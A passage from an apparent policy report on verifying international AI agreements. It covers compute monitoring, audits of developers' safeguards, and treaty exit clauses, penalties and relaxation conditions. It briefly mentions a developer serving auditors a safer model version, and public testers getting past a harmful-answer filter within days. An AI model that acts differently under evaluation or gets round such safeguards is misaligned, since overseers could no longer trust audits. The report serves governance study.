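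Whether an agreement lasts could depend on how quickly cheating can be detected and how much monitoring costs. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power keeps growing while the two countries wait, so the time a cheater needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive, and the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that governments should develop monitoring tools before they negotiate a pause.

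### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on training compute offers less protection as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but then they would have to detect smaller sites. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed a limit of 10²³ FLOP in 29 days.

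The draft treaty would instead restrict research that makes models more capable. Such research is much harder to check than chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers made about half of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible tests. Scher lists 28 ways to check research restrictions, including interviews, code reviews and resident auditors, and notes that perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. That number will matter less if AI systems do the research themselves.

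*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that holding back a given ability indefinitely is probably impossible, and proposes using the time a limit gains to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is a more realistic aim than a permanent limit, but it makes the agreement only as useful as the preparations that accompany it.

### Commercial and military secrets

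To confirm what a site computed, inspectors may need to re-run samples of its work. This requires the code, data and model, all of which a rival state would want. The monitoring devices are also a risk, since their makers could equip them to spy on a site or sabotage it.

Most proposals try to let inspectors test the evidence without taking it away. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes using network taps to record a site's traffic. The two sides would then re-run samples on computers that each trusts and compare the results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how the operator can keep the readable data. The operator commits in advance to a record it cannot later change, and the inspectors then choose random parts to test in a secure environment that reveals only an agreed result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O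 Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to make such a record for all data entering or leaving a cluster.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to run the tests. The operator could re-run the work inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, the inspectors could re-run it inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else.

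Cost should not be the main obstacle to installing network taps at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the network inside is harder because far more data passes between the chips than in and out of the site.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. This seems achievable for commercial models, since the UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. Military work is harder, because even a secure test might reveal that a project exists. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some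 risk of this kind when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But if a state exempts its military data centres altogether, it could use them to get around a limit on training compute.

### Checking a developer's promise about its safeguards

Many of the promises AI companies have made concern things that cannot be counted. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to block dangerous answers. Counting the developer's chips would not show whether it had done either. An auditor would need to read the company's records, test the model, and check whether the tested model is the one in use.

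Documents can show when the company ran its tests and who approved the release, but they are weaker evidence of how good the tests were. An auditor who reads only the company's own summary may repeat the summary's mistakes.

Testing the public product goes further, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that it misses models used only inside a company. A dishonest developer might also recognise the auditor's account and give it a safer version. Scher and Thiergart would address this by confirming that the evaluated code and weights are the same as those the company trained or deployed. Existing chips can help with this, but may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

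Even a test on the right model can't prove that a safeguard will hold. If an auditor makes 300 attempts to get past it and all of them fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below about 1%. Out of a million similar attempts, thousands could still succeed. The figure also doesn't apply to methods the auditor never tried, which attackers will look for.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety testing, safeguards and evaluation results among the claims that technology might one day verify without exposing a developer's secrets. Such technology could prove that a developer ran a certain test and got a certain result, but not that the test measures the danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even if the security problems are solved, because the science of evaluation is still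 young.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor should be able to choose the tests and keep some of them secret until they begin, so that the audit can reveal more than the company wants known. Like CAISI, the US government's testing body, the auditor needs a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. Comparing it with the released version shows how much the safeguards help. To check promises about internal use, the auditor also needs records of which models staff are running. Private conversations with employees can reveal tests that the company left out of its files. A few days before a launch are unlikely to be enough time for all this.

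An auditor's independence depends on who can punish it for reporting bad news. A company that chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to renew the contract has considerable influence over it, even if nobody is dishonest. The six US companies that promised external auditors in September 2026 may keep all three powers. A regulator or a shared industry fund could appoint and pay auditors instead, and a waiting period could stop them from taking jobs at companies they have just examined. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

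Auditors need both access and independence. An independent auditor who sees only documents can't confirm anything beyond them. An auditor who has complete access but isn't independent may find a serious fault and be unable to tell anyone. Auditors should therefore be free to report to a regulator, and to publish at least their conclusions, without the company's approval. Some technical details have to stay confidential because they would help attackers.

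A useful audit report would also list what the auditor asked for and did not get. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. A company may have good reasons to withhold a file, but readers need to know that it did before they rely on the auditor's finding.

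## Exit clauses and penalties in older treaties and in drafts for AI

Detecting a violation changes little unless somebody acts on it. An AI agreement would need terms for responding to violations, as well as terms on how a party may leave and when the limits should loosen. The evidence on such terms comes from older treaties, and scholars disagree about what it shows.

### Why states keep most of their treaties

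States seem to comply with most treaties most of the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains this largely without appeal to punishment. Governments lack the time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials follow the established rule, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win over their colleagues. Negotiators have also usually fitted the treaty to their governments' interests before anyone signs.

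Chayes and Chayes think states usually fall short of their commitments because a rule is unclear, because they lack money or skill, or because of economic or social changes beyond their control. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would rather settle disputes over what the rules mean, help states that struggle, and make everyone's conduct easier to see. They think a high chance of discovery can deter even a deliberate cheat without any sanction, because a violation brings less benefit if others discover it quickly.

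They concede that nobody can prove their starting assumption or the opposite one, that states break treaties whenever it suits them. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but deny that this makes penalties unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. They therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how much it changes what states would have done without it.

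They illustrate the point with a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation, but even a threat to end it permanently can't support a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result that deeper treaties need heavier penalties fits the condition for when a party gains by breaking a commitment.

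Chayes and Chayes mention a case that supports their critics. Members of the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

They also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. That standard is reasonable for many kinds of pollution, where a few violations slow progress without ruining it, but it is a poor one for a ban on training very dangerous AI models, because a single violation could produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

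### Ozone, North Korea and missile defence

Both sides can claim the ozone treaties as a success. In 1985 states adopted a convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. *Lessons for COP30* reports that the world has since phased out 98% of these substances. No state has left either treaty.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1990, money to pay for the change, the kind of help Chayes and Chayes recommend. It also penalizes countries that stay outside it by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. Chemical companies developed substitutes too, which made compliance cheaper. The case does not show which of these mattered most, but it does show that help and penalties can work together.

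The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, fits the critics' account better. Only one of its roughly 190 members, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal, but most members had no serious plan to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want nuclear weapons, never signed.

North Korea can't easily blame an unclear rule or a lack of capacity, since the treaty required it to refrain from doing something. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It cited American hostility and a resolution by the IAEA, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty. Finke notes that many states still do not recognise the withdrawal.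 The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, and strengthened them repeatedly, but the country kept its weapons. Downs and colleagues' argument explains why it wanted to cheat. The aftermath shows that even heavy penalties can fail against a government that values the forbidden thing enough and has already obtained it.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, without breaching it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying that the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The treaty had come to constrain what the government wanted to build, and Russia could not impose a penalty that would have changed the decision. Neither unclear terms nor an inability to comply explains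 the withdrawal. Still, Chayes and Chayes could fairly point out that the United States followed the exit procedure when it could have built the defences in secret or stretched the treaty's wording.

A limit on frontier AI training would resemble the two weapons treaties more than a technical regulation. It would require leading states to give up something they badly want, and its requirements would be clear to them. Unclear rules and lack of capacity better explain failures to test models properly or report incidents than they would explain breaches of a training limit.

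### What evaluations of treaties have found

Case studies can support almost any theory, because the author chooses the cases. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) instead gathers the quantitative studies of whether treaties worked. Its search of about 24,000 records found 224 studies, of which 82 were good enough to combine in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with one of the researchers in Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*

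The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted the results to a common statistical scale. It then compared six fields:

| Field | Measurable effect in the intended direction |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes, consistently |
| Environment | No |
| Human rights | No |
| Humanitarian crises | No |
| Maritime issues | No |
| Security | No |

These are averages, so environmental treaties can perform poorly as a group even though the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child saw more child labour and worse human-rights practices. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they do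 not comply.

The researchers also compared treaty procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. The team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the features to examine, so the comparison was planned in advance.

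Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. One likely reason is that a trade agreement gives its members access to each other's markets, which they can withhold from a member that cheats. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups have to weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

Studies that measured effects soon after signing found larger ones than studies that measured them after ratification or entry into force. The researchers infer that negotiation and attention may change conduct more than legal duties do. If that is right, penalties do not fully explain the effects, even in a study whose findings support them.

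### How far the findings apply to AI

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is too strong for AI. Their sample contained no AI treaty, and it left out all bilateral agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the American-Soviet agreements on nuclear arsenals, which are the nearest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

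Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to tell whether they had an effect. Effects are especially hard to detect for a security treaty, because success may mean that a war or a weapons programme never happened.

The result on enforcement is also weakened because states choose whether to accept penalties, a problem that Downs and colleagues' orchestra example illustrates. Penalties will look more effective than they are if states that already intend to comply accept them more readily, and less effective if negotiators add them mainly where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Comparing existing treaties can't easily separate these biases from a real effect.

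The finding on transparency may apply least to AI agreements. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments often learn of it and do nothing, since the abuse does not threaten them. But if one side of a two-party AI agreement discovered a violation, it could resume training, as in Gan's model, which could penalize the violator even if the agreement specified no penalty. This works less well in a large group, where each member may wait for another to respond.

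The synthesis covers neither company pledges nor EU legislation. It is best read as a warning against relying only on reports and review meetings. A government that claims such a treaty will restrain a powerful state should be able to explain what that state would lose by ignoring the treaty.

### The default rules on leaving a treaty

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty without a breach by another party, either by following the treaty's exit terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 forbids unilateral withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

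There is no agreement on which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* recounts that Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, proposed two lists in 1963. Under his proposal, states could leave agreements on trade or technical cooperation, but treaties of peace or disarmament would continue indefinitely. The drafters could not agree on the lists and adopted vaguer wording instead. Some governments would see a treaty that capped training compute as disarmament, while others would see it as industry regulation. If the treaty had no exit clause, they would probably disagree about whether states could leave it.

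A state may be unable to leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Human Rights Committee and the UN secretary-general both rejected the attempt, for different reasons. Three years later North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant, which was some evidence that it accepted its membership, although it hardly showed respect for the covenant's rights.

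A state that withdraws from a treaty must still meet its obligations in full during the notice period, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it remains responsible afterwards for earlier breaches. A state caught breaking a treaty therefore cannot escape responsibility by announcing its withdrawal.

The remaining escape is Article 62, the narrow rule on changed circumstances, which requires that the change was unforeseen. Governments would sign a treaty on frontier AI largely because they expected rapid progress, so they could not easily call a sudden advance unforeseen. According to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016), lawyers also disagree about whether the rule is valid and usable in practice. A state that expects to need a way out would be unwise to rely on Article 62.

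### Whether an exit clause helps

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiate without knowing how their partners will behave or how conditions will change. If they can leave a treaty that turns out badly, more of them should be willing to join, and they may accept stricter duties. A legal exit also gives a government that no longer wants to comply an alternative to cheating in secret. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that a long notice period should reassure the other members, because no member can leave suddenly to take advantage of them.

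The objection is that the same clause lets a state leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who expect this will invest less in complying themselves. A state can also threaten to leave to extract concessions. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, then rejoined. In an AI agreement, the leading developer's home state would have this leverage from the start.

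Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, took a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, and Helfer reports that 60% of them had an exit clause. Almost all the human-rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did, perhaps because states fear sudden departures most when their safety depends on the treaty. But most of the sampled agreements had only two parties, and the figures don't measure whether exit clauses persuade states to join.

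States seldom withdraw from treaties. In an earlier study, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, had any withdrawals, and those averaged about eight each. This suggests that the fear of easy exit is exaggerated for most treaties. The finding is less reassuring for an AI treaty, because many of those agreements required so little that no member had a reason to leave.

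The terms vary widely among the treaties that writers on AI most often cite.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Must a state give reasons? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | No | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | Yes | North Korea, disputed |
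| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | No | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | Yes | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | No | United States, twice |

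The duty to give reasons for leaving a treaty restrains a state less than it seems to. The arms-control treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Other governments can dispute its reasons, as many did with North Korea, but the clause doesn't appoint anyone to rule on them.

Waiting periods restrain a state more. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the country had to remain until November 2020 because the agreement bars states from giving notice in their first three years and then requires a year's notice. His successor brought it back within four months. According to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, only a year after notice, because the three-year period had already expired.

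A state can also stay in a treaty and neglect it. Finke reports that parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. Exit clauses can't prevent this kind of neglect, and the agreement has no penalty for it.

### Twelve months' notice and protective action

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take protective action against it to disrupt dangerous AI development. They would first use measures such as sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

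The paper argues that a halt fails if anyone important continues. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A clause that let members leave and build whatever they liked would put the treaty's purpose at risk.

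Some older treaties also impose duties that outlast membership. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets negotiators depart from the default rule that a state is free once it has left, and many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace. But these treaties only preserve old obligations, whereas the AI draft would expose a former member to coercion. Export controls are fairly easy to justify in law, but an attack on a data centre is harder to justify because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

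The threat would also be most convincing against small countries, where it is needed least. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably stop a small country from buying chips. But if either the United States or China left, the other would have to take the risk of disrupting a nuclear power's data centres, and both governments would know this when they signed.

For smaller states, the terms remove most of the insurance that an exit clause normally provides. These states may still have reason to join, because the coalition also intends to suppress dangerous AI development in countries that never join. Staying out would give a state no more freedom to build superintelligence than leaving would, and members would get benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

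### Deciding when the limits should loosen

A halt that could last decades needs a way to end once the danger has passed. In a paper presented in July 2026, Finke surveyed older treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly deal with individual states that want to leave early.

Finke therefore proposes relaxation conditions, which would raise a cap on training compute once the parties had met them. A good condition would track the actual risk, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. Finke rates seven options, and the first of these tests, accuracy, separates them best:

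| Option | Accuracy, according to Finke | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No condition, so changes need everyone's consent | Medium | The limit may outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Low | Developers can prepare for the day the limit ends |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Parties may dispute whether the reasons are good |
| No serious AI incidents for a time | Medium | Safety under the limit does not prove safety without it, and someone could stage an incident |
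| A single global AI project | Medium | It needs exceptional cooperation and could become very powerful |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Nobody agrees how to measure it |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | It postpones the hardest question |

One of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to measure preparedness. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a system that blocks harmful answers, and none got past it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first test as proof of safety would have loosened its limits too soon.

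Finke recommends combining several options in a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The proposal draws on the ozone convention, which began with research and left specific limits to a later protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, the AI limits would apply from the start, and only the conditions for loosening them would come later.

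Many existing treaties have fixed terms. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use them more when the future is less certain, and Helfer reports that two-thirds of the 146 treaties in Koremenos's sample had one.

The weakness is that the parties must agree to any extension, so a state that wants the limits gone could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would stop a single small state from doing this. This would not work against the United States or China, because no subset that excluded either would be credible. If the limits instead continued until the parties agreed to loosen them, a state that benefited from the limits could keep them in place indefinitely.

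### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke would also let a single state leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice instead of twelve. The shorter period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free to respond before that country can overtake them.

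Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. The outsider would therefore need a facility of about that size. Developers' fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. If a member gives notice on the day construction begins, a four-month notice period would end as the new site opens.

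This treats the notice period, N, as equal to the building time, B. A more realistic version would subtract the time the member needs to discover the construction, D, and to restart its own programme, R:

N ≤ B − D − R

If discovery and restarting take a month each, a four-month build leaves only two months for notice, and a twelve-month build leaves ten. The time available for notice therefore depends heavily on whether one treats the fastest project on record as typical, and on how well intelligence agencies watch countries outside the agreement.

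Other considerations allow a longer notice period. A run at the limit would only bring the outsider level with the members, and the outsider would still need more computing to get ahead. Finke also acknowledges that reliable monitoring of chips would give earlier warning, which would allow more time. Members who all saw the same threat could agree to raise the limit together, so individual withdrawal matters mainly when the others refuse.

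The derivation works badly for a stricter limit. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the November 2025 draft, a banned run would need so few chips that they would fit in an existing building. B would then be close to zero, so no notice period would be short enough. A treaty with such a low cap would have to stop outsiders from obtaining the chips at all, as the draft is meant to do.

The scenario also leaves out the danger that a member could prepare to leave while still in the agreement. The United States and China already have large data centres, so neither would have to build one after leaving. Either government could prepare its researchers and plans in secret, give notice, and start training four months later, leaving its rival only those four months to react. With twelve months' notice, inspectors would keep their access for a year, and the other members would have longer to persuade that government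 to stay.

Four months' notice is short compared with older treaties, but not extreme. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, and three of the arms-control treaties in the table require only three months. Finke adds that if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, the agreement should have no withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd example, because any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

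If the notice period is too long, a government that believes it faces an emergency may openly break the treaty instead of waiting. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring twelve months' notice from a state that withdraws on its own, while letting members jointly raise the treaty's limit much faster when a non-member approaches that limit. A member that feared a non-member could then respond quickly, while one that simply wanted to race would still have to wait.
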